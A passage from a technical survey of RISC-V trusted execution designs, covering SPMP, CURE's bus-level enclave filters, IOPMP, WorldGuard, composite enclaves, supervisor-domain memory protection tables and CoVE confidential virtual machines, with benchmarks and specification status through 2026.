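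HPMP does not use the guarded page table, although Penglai had already grouped its page-table pages in one region to trap changes to them. The two designs suit different workloads, since a guarded page table slows the system when the kernel changes a mapping, and a permission table slows it when a program touches many pages.

### Supervisor-level PMP and OP-TEE

In 2019, Du, Lu and colleagues proposed in *Penglai-Enclave* a second set of PMP-like registers that S-mode software could control. This part of the research became a RISC-V standard, unlike the guarded page table and the Merkle tree. They intended the registers to protect applications on small devices without page tables and to separate many enclaves inside one PMP region. They demonstrated the registers with a chain of up to 100 enclaves on the Nuclei N200, a 32-bit processor without paging.

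*RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* (2026), edited by Dong Du and Bicheng Yang of the Penglai group, specifies an extension that RISC-V International ratified in August 2026. The extension allows up to 64 entries per hart and uses the same address matching as PMP. On a small device, the monitor uses PMP to limit the operating system, and the operating system uses SPMP to keep its applications apart. Every access from S-mode or U-mode has to pass both checks. M-mode software can lock SPMP entries so that an attacker who takes over the operating system cannot change them.

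Under the standard, the hart stops checking SPMP entries when software turns on page tables. The extension is therefore useful for microcontrollers but has no effect on a server that runs Linux with page tables.

The rule also prevents a processor that follows the ratified standard from running Dep-TEE as designed, because Pan and colleagues used SPMP and page tables together to counter Rowhammer. A flipped bit in a page table can still produce a wrong address, but the SPMP registers then block the access. As in Coffer, the monitor reloads the registers at each switch, so the number of registers does not limit the number of enclaves, though each enclave needs a contiguous block of memory. Enclaves can also pass a shared buffer to one another through a change of registers, without copying or encrypting the data. On an FPGA version of the XiangShan processor, this transfer was 10 to 1,000 times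 faster than in the PMP version of Penglai and worked for at least 100 pairs of enclaves.

The Penglai project has also contributed to firmware for commercial processors. OP-TEE is an open-source operating system for trusted applications, such as payment clients and copy protection, and is widely used on mobile devices. When it runs beside Linux, the firmware has to isolate the two from each other. OpenSBI could already divide a machine into isolated domains, but each hart belonged permanently to one domain, so a hart reserved for OP-TEE would be idle most of the time.

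*Towards Generic RISC-V TEE Ecosystem with Penglai and OP-TEE* (Feng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy that came out of the Penglai project. When Linux requests a trusted service, OpenSBI saves the hart's registers, changes the PMP settings and the DMA filter, and resumes OP-TEE on the same hart. OpenSBI switches back to Linux afterwards. OpenSBI's maintainers have accepted the code, and the team ran OP-TEE on boards from the RISC-V processor designers Andes and Nuclei.

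On the Andes board, OP-TEE and its applications share a reserved 16 MB region. Both ports isolate memory with PMP instead of guarded page tables or an integrity tree, so this work brings Penglai's domain switching to commercial hardware, but not its page-level isolation or replay protection. Devices are also a weak point because the Andes version of OP-TEE could not distinguish its own devices' interrupts from those meant for Linux, so it passed all external interrupts to Linux.

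## CURE's access control on the system bus

*WorldGuard Support in OpenSBI* (2026) describes PMP as "CPU-local" because it does not cover DMA. A hostile operating system can therefore use an accelerator it controls on the same chip to copy an enclave's memory into an ordinary buffer.

Sanctum keeps all devices out of enclave memory, so an enclave cannot use an accelerator. CURE puts access checks on the system bus, which connects harts, devices and memory, so that trusted software can bind a device to one enclave and block all other access to it.

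### Identifiers and filters

CURE adds a register to every core to hold the identifier (ID) of the enclave the core is running. In the prototype by Bahmani and colleagues, the ID has four bits, which gives 16 values. The operating system has ID 0, the firmware 0xE and the security monitor 0xF, which leaves 13 for enclaves. The core attaches its ID to every read or write it sends over the bus. This includes the page walker's reads, so a hostile enclave gains nothing by pointing its page tables at memory it doesn't own.

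The team had to extend TileLink, the bus protocol of the Rocket chip, to carry the ID. Arm's widely used AXI4 protocol already has optional signals that could carry it.

Three kinds of filter accept or refuse requests, and only the monitor can configure them:

- The memory filter sits in front of main memory and has one address range for each enclave. An enclave can access only its own range. The operating system can access whatever does not belong to an enclave, the firmware or the monitor.
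- The peripheral filter guards the control registers through which software operates each device. It records which IDs may read or write them.
- A DMA filter sits at each port where a device connects to the bus and limits the device to one range of memory.

DMA devices do not need their own IDs, because each device belongs to only one enclave at a time and its port identifies it.

Suppose enclave 5 owns the 256 MB of memory from 0x90000000 and wants to use an accelerator. The monitor lets only ID 5 write to the accelerator's control registers and limits the accelerator to a 16 MB buffer at 0x9F000000, inside the enclave's memory. A job then runs as follows:

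1. The enclave writes its input to the buffer. The core attaches ID 5, and the memory filter accepts the write because the address is in enclave 5's range.
2. The enclave writes the buffer's address to the accelerator's control registers. The peripheral filter accepts this because ID 5 has permission.
3. The accelerator reads from 0x9F000040. Its DMA filter finds the address in the permitted range and lets the request through.
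4. The accelerator writes the result to the buffer, and the enclave reads it.

A hostile operating system might order a network card to read 0x9F000040. The card's DMA filter permits access only to the operating system's network buffers, so it redirects the request to an unused region filled with zeros, and the bus interrupts the monitor to report the violation. If the operating system itself tries to read the buffer or write to the accelerator's registers, the other two filters block the request because it carries ID 0.

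The filters add no delay because they work in the same clock cycle in which the bus selects the next request. Caches need an extra precaution because a write can wait in a core's private cache and reach the bus later, when the core may have a different ID. A hostile enclave could leave malicious data in the cache for the core to write out with the monitor's unlimited access. The core therefore flushes its private cache before it switches to the monitor's ID.

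The enclave and the accelerator can exchange data without encryption because no other software or device can reach the buffer, but this does not protect the data from someone with a probe. The monitor also clears a device's internal memory before giving the device to a new owner. Bahmani and colleagues assume that the processor can do this for any device. That is a strong assumption for an AI accelerator, which may have many gigabytes of memory, as well as caches and registers that outside software cannot reach.

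### Three types of enclave

Because CURE identifies an enclave by its ID rather than its privilege mode, the boundary can go almost anywhere in the software:

| Type | What it contains | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| User-space | One process, which relies on the operating system for services | Short tasks that can encrypt everything they send out, such as payments and one-time passwords |
| Self-contained | A kernel, with or without applications, on its own cores | Tasks that depend on devices, such as fingerprint login or machine learning on an accelerator |
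| Sub-space | Part of the software in one privilege mode | Separating the monitor from the rest of the firmware |

A user-space enclave cannot contain a device driver. If it used an accelerator, its data would pass through a driver in the untrusted operating system, so a program that needs an accelerator belongs in a self-contained enclave. The prototype used Linux as the kernel for these enclaves, which adds only about 3 MB to the program but puts the entire kernel in the enclave's TCB. A smaller kernel would reduce the TCB, but someone would have to write the accelerator's driver for it.

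The sub-space enclave protects the monitor from buggy firmware that shares M-mode with it, a problem Dorami later addressed with Smepmp. The memory filter keeps the firmware out of the monitor's memory. The hardware also lets only code running with ID 0xF change the ID register or the trap handler's address, and it sets the ID to 0xF when a trap enters the monitor. CURE therefore doesn't need Dorami's scan for forbidden instructions, but it needs a modified core. The separation leaves 3,286 lines of firmware outside the TCB. The monitor has 544 lines, plus 2,586 lines of cryptography.

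### What the prototype cost

Bahmani and colleagues built CURE on an FPGA with two in-order Rocket cores. They measured its size in look-up tables, the basic logic blocks of an FPGA:

| Addition | Look-up tables | Increase over the original chip |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the ID over the bus | 211 | 0.4% |
| Memory filter | 5,276 | 8.6% |
| Peripheral filter, per device | 248 | 0.4% |
| DMA filter, per device | 112 | 0.2% |

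Binding a device to an enclave therefore takes very little logic. The memory filter is larger because it has separate registers for each possible enclave, so a chip that supports hundreds of enclaves would need a much larger one.

The paper's abstract gives an average slowdown of 15.33%, which applies only to self-contained enclaves. User-space enclaves were slower on the same benchmarks:

| Test | Ordinary process | User-space enclave | Self-contained enclave |
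|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 0.7 ms | 23.9 ms | 413.7 ms |
| Switching to the operating system | 0.008 ms | 0.025 ms | 53.3 ms |
| Switching back | 0.078 ms | 0.084 ms | 194.7 ms |
| Slowdown on rv8 and CoreMark (geometric mean) | – | 19.70% | 15.33% |
| Slowdown on the stress-ng test, on one and two cores | – | Not tested | 0.9% |

The team reported no separate slowdown for the sub-space enclave, which holds the monitor and not an application.

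The largest slowdowns came from programs that often ask the operating system for memory, such as qsort, which made 48,846 system calls in one run. In a user-space enclave, the monitor has to check each new page-table entry and copy it into the enclave, whereas a self-contained enclave manages its own page tables. The long switching times for self-contained enclaves are a worst case. Linux could not yet suspend itself on RISC-V, so the team shut down and rebooted the enclave's kernel at every switch.

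None of these benchmarks used an accelerator, although supporting one was a main reason for the design. The prototype shows that the filters are small, but it does not measure how fast a large model would run behind them. Its 32-bit address registers cover only 4 GB, and each enclave and each DMA device gets a single address range. Bahmani and colleagues also note that devices that exchange data directly, without going through main memory, would need additional registers. Large AI models often run on several accelerators that exchange data this way.

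### Virtual machines on CURE

CURE's design allows an enclave to hold a complete virtual machine, but Rocket had no finished hypervisor support at the time. *VirTEE* (Wang, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) added this feature to an emulated version of the hardware. Its enclave monitor, a small hypervisor of about 6,700 lines, runs in the same enclave as the virtual machine. The security monitor still runs in M-mode and decides which memory belongs to which enclave.

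The guest needs no changes because the enclave monitor intercepts its attempts to use a device. For example, if Linux in the guest writes memory pages to disk, the enclave monitor encrypts them before passing them to the real disk, which is untrusted.

The enclave monitor can also move a running virtual machine to another server, which most enclave designs cannot do because nothing outside the enclave may read its memory. It first attests the destination and sets up an encrypted connection. It then copies the memory while the guest keeps running, and the hardware marks each page the guest changes. Finally, the monitor pauses the guest and sends only the changed pages and the device state, which keeps the interruption short.

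Wang and colleagues tested VirTEE in the QEMU emulator on a laptop and did not measure the overhead of CURE's filters. They gave the guest only a serial console and a disk. The enclave monitor can in principle imitate any device, but imitating a modern accelerator's many registers would be far harder than imitating a disk's. VirTEE makes CURE more practical for ordinary cloud software but adds no evidence about AI accelerators.

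### IOPMP: rules for each requester

RISC-V International has been developing two specifications that also place checks on the bus. One of them, IOPMP, applies PMP-like rules to devices. Each request carries a number that identifies the device, or the channel of a device, that made it. According to Sahita and colleagues, the checker compares this number, the address range and the type of access (read, write or execute) with its rules.

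IOPMP groups its rules into sets, and each requester has a bitmap that shows which sets apply to it. Suppose set 0 allows access to the operating system's buffers and set 1 allows access to an enclave's buffer. An accelerator that works for the operating system has only bit 0 on. To give the accelerator to the enclave, the monitor turns bit 0 off and bit 1 on with a single write, without editing any rules. CURE's DMA filter allows one range per device, whereas IOPMP can allow a device many ranges and apply different rules to the device's channels.

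IOPMP stores its rules on the chip and checks them with a fixed delay. An IOMMU keeps its tables in main memory, where reading them takes time and an attacker with physical access might change them. Software can also lock some or all of IOPMP's rules so that an attacker who later takes over M-mode cannot loosen them. Unlike an IOMMU, however, IOPMP does not translate addresses, and on-chip storage limits how many rules it can hold.

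RISC-V International has ratified the IOMMU specification (*RISC-V IOMMU Architecture Specification*, 2026) but not the IOPMP specification. Its *RISC-V Vote Status* lists a 22 to 1 vote, which closed on 1 July 2026, on giving the IOPMP working group another year. The list runs to August 2026 and includes no vote on the IOPMP specification. Chip designers who implement the draft risk having to change their designs later.

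### WorldGuard: worlds fixed at boot

The processor company SiFive gave its WorldGuard design to RISC-V International as a common security model, according to EE World's *Security model provides system level approach to securing RISC-V designs*. WorldGuard divides a chip into worlds, each with a world ID. Harts and devices attach this ID to their requests, and checkers in front of memory and peripherals allow or block each request, much as in CURE.

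RISC-V International's *Worldguard* describes three levels of support in a hart. At the simplest level, the hart permanently belongs to one world. The second level lets M-mode software choose the world for less privileged software, so one hart can serve several worlds in turn. The third lets M-mode software delegate some of this choice to the operating system or hypervisor.

WorldGuard differs from CURE mainly in when memory and devices are assigned. CURE's monitor changes its filters whenever an enclave starts or stops, while in WorldGuard trusted software is meant to divide memory and devices among the worlds at boot and keep that division until the next reset. This suits a phone or a car, whose manufacturer knows in advance that it will run Linux beside a payment system or a brake controller. It works poorly for a cloud server because the provider would have to restart the machine to give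 a new tenant its own world.

*WorldGuard Support in OpenSBI* documents an implementation of this division of work. At boot, the firmware programs every checker from a description of the hardware. It keeps an old rule for its own memory active until the new rules are complete, so that it can't lock itself out partway through. When a hart later switches software domains, the firmware changes only the hart's world ID. In a test on QEMU, a write to a forbidden address caused a fault, as intended.

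*RISC-V Needs Secure “Wheels”* (2024) argues that WorldGuard does not yet meet the needs of future cars because it works poorly with the hypervisor extension and has too few worlds. The paper proposes supporting up to 128 worlds.

SiFive has implemented WorldGuard in silicon, but ratification is behind schedule. RISC-V International planned for its board to approve the specification on 29 October 2025, but its *Ratified ISA Extensions*, whose newest entry is from that month, does not include it. The work now appears to continue under the name RISC-V Worlds. An internal review of Worlds ended on 2 February 2026, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*. This review comes before the freeze, after which only critical changes are possible, according to the organization's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*.

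Developers are already preparing software for the new version. In June, Lin (2026) proposed a Linux patch in *dt-bindings* that describes the Worlds extensions. In July, in *Add WorldGuard hwiso support*, Anup set aside a WorldGuard patch series for OpenSBI in favour of SiFive's Worlds series. The vote list to August 2026 has no ratification vote on Worlds either.

### Composite enclaves: attesting the device too

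CURE's filters can reserve an accelerator for an enclave, but they do not prove to a remote tenant which accelerator it is or what firmware it runs. *Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism, which is largely right. CURE's attestation covers the enclave's configuration file, which lists the devices the enclave needs, but includes nothing signed by a device.

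A composite enclave joins several isolated parts, some on the processor and some on devices. For example, an application that uses a GPU runs in one enclave, the GPU's driver runs in another, and the GPU with its firmware is the third part. The parts exchange data through shared memory, which Keystone's monitor protects from other software with additional PMP entries. The tenant attests each part separately. Each part's report lists the other parts connected to it, and the GPU signs its own report with a key from its manufacturer.

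The operating system still manages the hardware, so it could disconnect the GPU during a job and put another device in its place. If the driver did not notice, it would send the application's data to the wrong device. The monitor prevents this in three steps:

1. When the GPU disappears, the monitor makes the driver enclave the only owner of the memory they shared.
2. The operating system has to request a formal disconnection, through which the monitor notifies the driver enclave and frees the memory.
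3. Only then can a new device connect, and the tenant can attest it before sending more data.

Schneider and colleagues first tested this on an FPGA, with small Arduino boards that imitated a keyboard and other simple devices. The driver and device firmware contained about 2,500 lines of trusted code, and the changes to Keystone came to about 600 lines. A context switch took 4,950 cycles instead of 4,730, regardless of how much memory the parts shared. This increase is small, but the link to the devices carried only 1 MB per second, so the test does not show how an accelerator would perform.

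The design also uses up PMP entries quickly. If every part on the processor has one private and one shared region, 16 entries are enough for seven parts, or three applications with a driver each. The team relied on IOPMP, which was only a proposal at the time, to block DMA by other devices.

### Isolation inside a 4,096-core accelerator

In their second case study, which is closer to a real AI chip, Schneider and colleagues modified the design of an accelerator with 4,096 small RISC-V cores in clusters of eight. They describe its performance as comparable to that of machine-learning accelerators of the time. They gave each cluster four PMP entries and each core a circuit to enforce them, so that several tenants could use the accelerator at once without reading one another's memory. The accelerator's firmware, only 216 lines long, sets the entries and clears the cluster's local memory between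 tasks.

The extra check lengthened the slowest path through the core's circuits, so the clock had to drop from 750 to 666 MHz. The paper calls this a 15% reduction, though the two figures give 11%. The chip's area hardly changed. Schneider and colleagues calculated these figures from the circuit design and did not report running a machine-learning model. The lower clock speed would probably affect tasks limited by computation more than those that wait for memory.

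The case study shows that designers can isolate tenants from each other on a large accelerator with few changes to it, at least if it consists of RISC-V cores. Commercial GPUs have other architectures and much larger drivers. Schneider and colleagues put the open-source Linux driver for AMD GPUs at 3.3 million lines, or 500,000 without its header files. A driver enclave for such a GPU would have a TCB hundreds of times larger than the one in their first prototype, unless someone reduced the driver to the functions the application needs.

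### Checking whole jobs as well as addresses

Address filters cannot check whether a permitted program has given an accelerator the correct job. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) gives the example of software that changes one address in a job, so that the accelerator writes its result to the wrong buffer. If the software has permission to use the accelerator and the buffer is in an allowed range, each request passes the filter. The software could also resubmit an old job.

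WADJET puts a gate between the processor and the accelerator's control registers. A separate trusted board approves each job by encrypting the complete list of register writes with a sequence number. The gate decrypts and checks the whole list before passing on any of it, and it rejects repeated sequence numbers. El-Hadedy tested the gate on a small chip that ran a language model. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 tampered or replayed jobs. It added about 10 microseconds to each job, or about 2 milliseconds to each pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs.

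CURE partly avoids this problem, because a hostile operating system cannot submit jobs to an accelerator that belongs to an enclave. The enclave's own driver still can, so a bug in half a million lines of driver code could do the same damage. WADJET would limit that damage, but it doesn't protect the data in memory and would have to work alongside filters like CURE's. The test chip also used an Arm processor rather than a RISC-V one.

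Some designs build protection into the neural-network accelerator itself. El-Hadedy describes GuardNN, an FPGA prototype that signs hashes of a run's input, weights, instructions and output. The tenant can then detect tampering, but only after the run has finished.

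## Supervisor domains and memory protection tables

Sanctum, Penglai and CURE each changed the processor differently. A hypervisor adapted to one would not work on the others, and a chip company that adopted any of them would have to maintain its own monitor. PMP is standard, but it has too few entries for a cloud host, where the hypervisor allocates pages scattered across physical memory.

RISC-V International's draft extensions for supervisor domains keep memory permissions in a table in memory, which can cover every page. The August 2025 white paper by Sahita and colleagues explains how to build a TEE with these extensions. Engineers from Rivos, Qualcomm, IBM, Alibaba and about a dozen other organisations contributed to it.

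### A second dimension beside the privilege modes

The privilege modes separate software vertically, so that a hypervisor controls its guests and M-mode controls the hypervisor. Supervisor domains add a horizontal separation between operating systems or hypervisors in the same mode, by giving each domain its own physical memory and devices:

| Mode | Host domain | Confidential domain |
|---|---|---|
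| VS and VU | Ordinary virtual machines | Confidential virtual machines |
| HS | Linux and its hypervisor | A small trusted manager |
| M | Root domain security manager | The same root domain security manager |

Without supervisor domains, an untrusted hypervisor and a trusted manager in HS-mode could both access all the memory that PMP leaves open to that mode. Putting them in separate domains prevents the hypervisor from accessing the other domain's memory, whatever addresses it puts in its page tables.

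The drafts call the security monitor the root domain security manager (RDSM). It assigns memory to each domain and switches harts between domains. To request a switch, S-mode software executes an ECALL, which enters the RDSM at a fixed entry point. The RDSM saves the hart's registers, selects the other domain's memory table, loads that domain's registers and resumes it. An interrupt can also end a domain's turn, and the RDSM then chooses which domain runs next. Each hart runs one domain at a time, but different harts can run different domains.

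The RDSM only separates domains from one another. Inside a domain, the operating system or hypervisor separates programs and virtual machines with ordinary page tables. A cloud host therefore needs only two domains, however many tenants it has, provided the tenants trust the confidential domain's manager.

Every domain has to trust the RDSM, so every attestation report should include the RDSM's measurement. The firmware patches described below put the RDSM's memory-table code in OpenSBI, so a bug elsewhere in the M-mode firmware could expose every domain. Kuhne and colleagues raised the same problem about Keystone. Smepmp can restrict the RDSM's access to the domains' memory, with the limits already described.

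### The register that selects a domain

The Smsdid extension adds a register called `mmpt`, which only M-mode software can change. On a 64-bit hart, according to the draft chapter *Smsdid*, it has three fields:

| Field | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PPN | 0 to 43 | Physical page number of the memory protection table's root |
| SDID | 52 to 57 | Supervisor domain identifier |
| MODE | 60 to 63 | Format of the table, or 0 for no table |

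Suppose domain 3 has its root table at physical address 0x80098000 and uses format 2. The page number is 0x80098, so the RDSM writes 0x2030000000080098, and this single write changes which memory the hart can access.

The domain identifier lets the hart keep cached translations from several domains at once. Two hypervisors in different domains may both assign the number 1 to their first guest virtual machine. The hart combines the guest's number with the domain's identifier to keep the two guests' translations separate, so it doesn't have to flush them all at every switch.

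In CURE and WorldGuard, each request carries the identifier over the bus to filters near the memory, which check it. The SDID is local to the hart, and the draft forbids using it to tag requests outside the hart. The hart instead checks each request before sending it. This avoids CURE's changes to the bus, but devices need a separate check, which a companion specification provides.

Six bits allow 64 identifiers, and a chip may implement fewer or none. The number of domains can still be unlimited, as Sahita and colleagues list it, because the RDSM can give an identifier to another domain after flushing whatever the hart cached under it.

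### Looking up a page's permissions

Smmpt, the second extension, defines the memory protection table (MPT), and each domain has its own. The hart first translates a virtual address as usual, then looks up the resulting physical address in the active domain's MPT, which contains permissions but no translations. PMP still applies.

There are three formats for 64-bit harts. Smmpt43 covers 43-bit physical addresses, or 8 TiB, with three levels of tables. Smmpt52 has four levels and Smmpt64 has five. The code by Pathak (2026) in *[RFC PATCH v2 2/5] mpt*, which adds the tables to OpenSBI, shows how the address bits select an entry. With Smmpt43, a load from physical address 0x48A2F1A10 takes these steps:

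1. Bits 34 to 42 of the address equal 1. The hart reads entry 1 of the root table and finds the address of a second table.
2. Bits 25 to 33 equal 69, and entry 69 of that table leads to a third.
3. Bits 16 to 24 equal 47. Entry 47 of the third table is a leaf, which holds the permissions of 16 neighbouring pages.
4. Bits 12 to 15 equal 1, so the hart uses the permissions of page 1, counting from 0.

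Each page has three permission bits, in the order execute, write, read. The value 011 allows reading and writing, 101 allows reading and executing, and 000 allows nothing. The draft reserves the two combinations that would allow writing without reading. If the hart reaches an invalid entry while walking the table, it denies the access, so the RDSM doesn't need to build tables for memory that a domain doesn't own.

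The hart must also check the addresses of the page tables it reads during translation. With a three-level page table, a three-level MPT can therefore add 12 memory references to a load. The two-level permission table in Du and colleagues' tests can add eight, and it slowed memory-intensive programs. Pathak's code nonetheless picks the widest format the chip offers, on the grounds that each format's address range is fixed, whereas a cache can shorten the lookup.

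### How large the tables are

An entry takes 8 bytes, and a table of 512 entries fills one 4 KiB page. (The root of Smmpt64 is larger.) For 1 TiB of memory at 4 KiB pages, the arithmetic is:

- 1 TiB contains 2⁴⁰ ÷ 2¹² = 2²⁸ pages. At 16 pages per entry, the lowest level needs 2²⁴ entries, which take 128 MiB.
- Those entries fill 32,768 tables. The middle level needs one entry for each of them, or 256 KiB.
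- The root uses only 64 entries but takes a full page of 4 KiB.

The total for a single domain is about 128.25 MiB, or 0.012% of the memory. If the host and confidential domains both needed per-page permissions for all of the memory, their two MPTs would take about 256.5 MiB.

An entry at a higher level can also be a leaf. Its 16 sets of permission bits then apply to larger blocks, called granules here, and no tables are needed below it:

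| Size of each granule | Memory covered by one entry | Tables for 1 TiB with Smmpt43 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 64 KiB | 128.25 MiB |
| 2 MiB | 32 MiB | 260 KiB |
| 1 GiB | 16 GiB | 4 KiB |

(The lowest level also has a shorthand for 2 MiB of identical permissions. It marks 32 neighbouring entries as a group with a single set of bits. All 32 entries must still be present, so this saves no table memory, though a hart could cache the group as one item.)

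The host breaks up large granules when it gives up single pages. To change the permission of one page in a 2 MiB granule, Pathak's code replaces the whole 32 MiB entry with a pointer to a new 4 KiB table and copies the old permissions into it. In the worst case, the host gives up one page in each 32 MiB of a 1 TiB machine, so it hands over only 128 MiB but its MPT grows to the full 128.25 MiB. A sensible host would therefore convert memory in large aligned blocks.

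### Moving a page between domains

Suppose page 0x48A2F1, which contains the address above, belongs to the host domain with SDID 0, and the confidential domain with SDID 1 needs it. The white paper describes revoking access, clearing the memory and granting access. With the fences, the transfer goes as follows:

1. The host's hypervisor selects the page, and a request to convert it reaches the RDSM.
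2. The RDSM sets the page's three bits in the host's MPT to 000, splitting a larger granule first if necessary.
3. It executes the MFENCE.PA instruction for this page and SDID 0, so that the hart stops using its cached copy of the old permission. Other harts may have cached it too, and each has to execute its own fence.
4. It clears the page and flushes any caches that could still hold the old contents.
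5. It sets the page's bits in the confidential domain's MPT and executes a fence for SDID 1.

The order matters because if the RDSM cleared the page before revoking the host's access, the host could write to it again. If it granted access before all the harts had finished their fences, a hart with the old permission could read the tenant's first secrets. The RDSM follows the same steps when it later returns the page to the host, and clearing the page then erases the tenant's data.

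If the hypervisor maps page 0x48A2F1 in its own page table and reads from it, the translation succeeds. The hart then finds 000 for that page in the host's MPT, and the load traps to the RDSM.

MFENCE.PA can apply to one address or all addresses, and to one domain or all domains. A simple processor may ignore the specified address and domain and discard everything, which is safe but slower. For large transfers, some processors also have MINVAL.PA, which lets the RDSM invalidate many pages between one pair of ordering instructions. Converting 2 MiB in 4 KiB pages would take 512 MINVAL.PA instructions but only one such pair.

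The host can also share a page with the confidential domain, for example to pass network packets. The RDSM then lists the page in both domains' MPTs, possibly with different permissions, so one domain could write to the page while the other could only read it.

The MPTs are in ordinary memory, where a hostile hypervisor could try to edit them. The RDSM therefore uses the MPTs to deny every domain access to the pages that hold them. The RDSM can still change the tables because it runs in M-mode, which is exempt from MPT checks.

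### Interrupts, debugging and counters

Memory permissions alone leave other ways to observe a domain. A second register, `msdcfg`, holds settings for several optional extensions that deal with these.

A device sends an interrupt when it finishes a job. If the interrupt goes to the wrong domain, that domain learns when the device was active. The Smsdia extension gives each domain its own set of interrupts, which the RDSM selects when the domain starts running. If an interrupt arrives for a domain that isn't running, the hart can notify the RDSM, which may then schedule that domain. Without Smsdia, the RDSM would have to receive and forward each interrupt itself.

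An external debugger could read a tenant's secrets, and a trace of executed instructions could reveal which branches a program took. One bit allows debugging of the current domain, and another allows tracing. The white paper requires the attestation report to include both settings, so a tenant can refuse to send secrets to a domain that allows debugging.

Servers have counters that measure how much shared cache and memory bandwidth each program uses. A host that could read a confidential domain's counters would see when the domain was busy, and perhaps what kind of work it was doing. To prevent this, the RDSM can give each domain a separate range of counter identifiers, such as 0 to 15 for the host and 16 to 31 for the confidential domain. It can also separate the identifiers that set cache and bandwidth limits, so the host can't change the confidential domain's limits to see how the domain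 reacts.

All of these are optional. If a chip implements none of them, `msdcfg` is permanently zero, and the chip can still correctly claim support for Smsdid and Smmpt. A tenant would have to check for each extension separately.

### From a stable draft to running code

The specification has taken longer than planned. An early plan in RISC-V International's *Specification Status* scheduled its milestones for 2023. By 2024, it had reached version 0.1 and had a first trial implementation for OpenSBI and the QEMU emulator (Sahita and Patra, *Updates on RISC-V Confidential Computing (CoVE) ISA, non-ISA*, 2024). The August 2025 white paper called the specification stable and set a target of ratification in the third quarter of 2025.

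"Stable" is an early stage in this process. The specification still has to pass a freeze and then a public review. RISC-V International explains that a review committee can ask for further changes at the freeze. In May 2026, the QEMU developer Daniel Henrique Barboza told Liu (2026), who was writing QEMU's support for the extensions, that version 0.4.9 had not changed since January and that the target was now the third quarter of 2026.

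Liu's patches had followed version 0.3.4 until then. *[PATCH v7 00/11] target/riscv*, by Liu (2026), lists the changes needed for 0.4.9, and the list is long for a specification so near its target. Both registers had new numbers, the fields in `mmpt` had moved, the MPT entries had a new format and the fence instructions had new names. Firmware for 0.4.9 would therefore not work on a chip built to 0.3.4. The specification has not changed since January, which is better evidence that it has settled than the word "stable".

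In July 2026, Liu and Pathak had separate QEMU implementations. Barboza reported that Pathak's OpenSBI patches worked with Pathak's version of QEMU but apparently not with Liu's. According to Liu (2026) in *[PATCH v8 00/11] target/riscv*, Pathak would then concentrate on OpenSBI and Liu on QEMU. The new version of Liu's patches corrected the encodings of the fence instructions. QEMU still treats both extensions as experimental.

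On 27 July, Pathak (2026) described the first results of the revised firmware in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/5] Add Smsdid and Smmpt supervisor domain protection*. Linux booted in QEMU with a four-level MPT active. A small test confirmed that S-mode software could reach the kernel's memory but not the firmware's. The emulated hart had all six identifier bits, enough for 64 domains, but only one domain appears in the boot log. Pathak lists development and testing with more than one domain as future work.

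The test shows only that the lookup works in an emulator. By default, the single domain could read, write and execute everything outside a few listed regions, and a single PMP entry can already protect firmware from Linux. The test does not demonstrate isolation between two domains, moving a page between them, or speed on a real chip.

The code also seems better suited to dividing memory at boot than to a cloud host that continually converts pages. It will not share another region with a domain that already has 32. The function that removes a region from a domain executes the fence only on its own hart, and other code would have to execute it on the other harts and clear the memory. The firmware allocates the MPTs from its own heap, and in Pathak's test the whole firmware region was about 1.6 MiB, far too small for the 128 MiB in the example above. These limitations are in the patches, which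 Pathak posted as a request for comments, and not in the specification.

OpenSBI's developers are also preparing to support several kinds of isolation hardware side by side. On 2 August, Patel (2026) followed up on *[PATCH v2 0/5] Extend hart protection abstraction for ID configuration*. This patch series gives the firmware a common way to set identifiers for supervisor domains, RISC-V Worlds, and cache and bandwidth limits.

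## Confidential virtual machines under CoVE

Supervisor domains separate the host from the confidential domain, but not the tenants inside that domain from one another. In the Confidential VM Extension (CoVE), a draft software interface from RISC-V International, a trusted program called the TEE security manager (TSM) separates the tenants. Each tenant gets a confidential virtual machine, which the drafts call a TEE virtual machine (TVM). The host's hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it cannot read a TVM's private memory or saved registers.

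### A whole machine instead of a process

A TVM contains its own firmware, kernel and applications. Sahita and colleagues based CoVE on the hypervisor extension so that tenants could move most applications into a TVM without rewriting them. A Keystone program, by contrast, can use only the services that the enclave's small runtime provides.

The guest's kernel needs some changes so that it requests attestation evidence, chooses which memory to share with the host, and treats the host's emulated devices as possibly hostile. Patra (2023), in *[RFC 00/48] RISC-V CoVE support*, proposed such changes for Linux, and one kernel image can serve as both host and guest. Users of a Linux distribution that included these changes would hardly notice them.

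The drawback is that the tenant's own kernel replaces the provider's in the TCB. This still clearly benefits a tenant who distrusts the provider, because the tenant chooses the guest kernel and can patch it. This arrangement does not protect against an attacker who breaks into the guest over the network.

### What the hypervisor keeps and what the TSM takes over

The hypervisor decides which TVM runs, when it runs and how much memory it gets. The TSM owns each TVM's second-stage (G-stage) page tables and the saved registers of its virtual processors. *RISC-V Confidential Computing* (Ortiz, 2025) describes the TSM as a passive component that does not schedule TVMs or handle interrupts and is therefore smaller than a full hypervisor. Intel's TDX module and Arm's Realm Management Monitor have the same role in their systems.

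When the TSM maps a guest page of tenant A to a physical page, it records A as the owner and never maps that physical page for tenant B. The guest's page tables are in A's private memory, so the hypervisor cannot tamper with either stage of the translation.

CoVE has three sets of calls. The host uses COVH to manage TVMs, the guest uses COVG to request services from the TSM, and COVI covers interrupts. In the main deployment model, the RDSM switches domains twice for each COVH call, once into the TSM and once back to the host.

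### Building a TVM

Docs.rs' *riscv-cove 0.0.0*, a library of definitions for programmers, lists 20 host calls. The host first asks for the TSM's version and the number of pages it needs for each TVM and each virtual processor. The TSM can then work without a large memory pool of its own, because the host donates memory as needed. After that, the host builds the TVM in these steps:

1. The host converts free pages to confidential memory. A stale TLB entry would still let it read them, so it has to start a global fence and then execute a local fence on every other hart. The TSM does not treat the pages as confidential until all harts have finished.
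2. It creates the TVM, donating an aligned 16 KiB block for the top level of the G-stage tables and further pages for the TVM's records. It could offer memory that it can still read, or a page that belongs to another TVM. The TSM checks the owner of each page and refuses both.
3. It donates pages for the lower levels of the G-stage tables. If it then tries to write a mapping into one of them, the MPT blocks the store.
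4. It declares which ranges of guest addresses are confidential. If it later tries to place an ordinary page, which it can read, in a confidential range, the TSM rejects the request.
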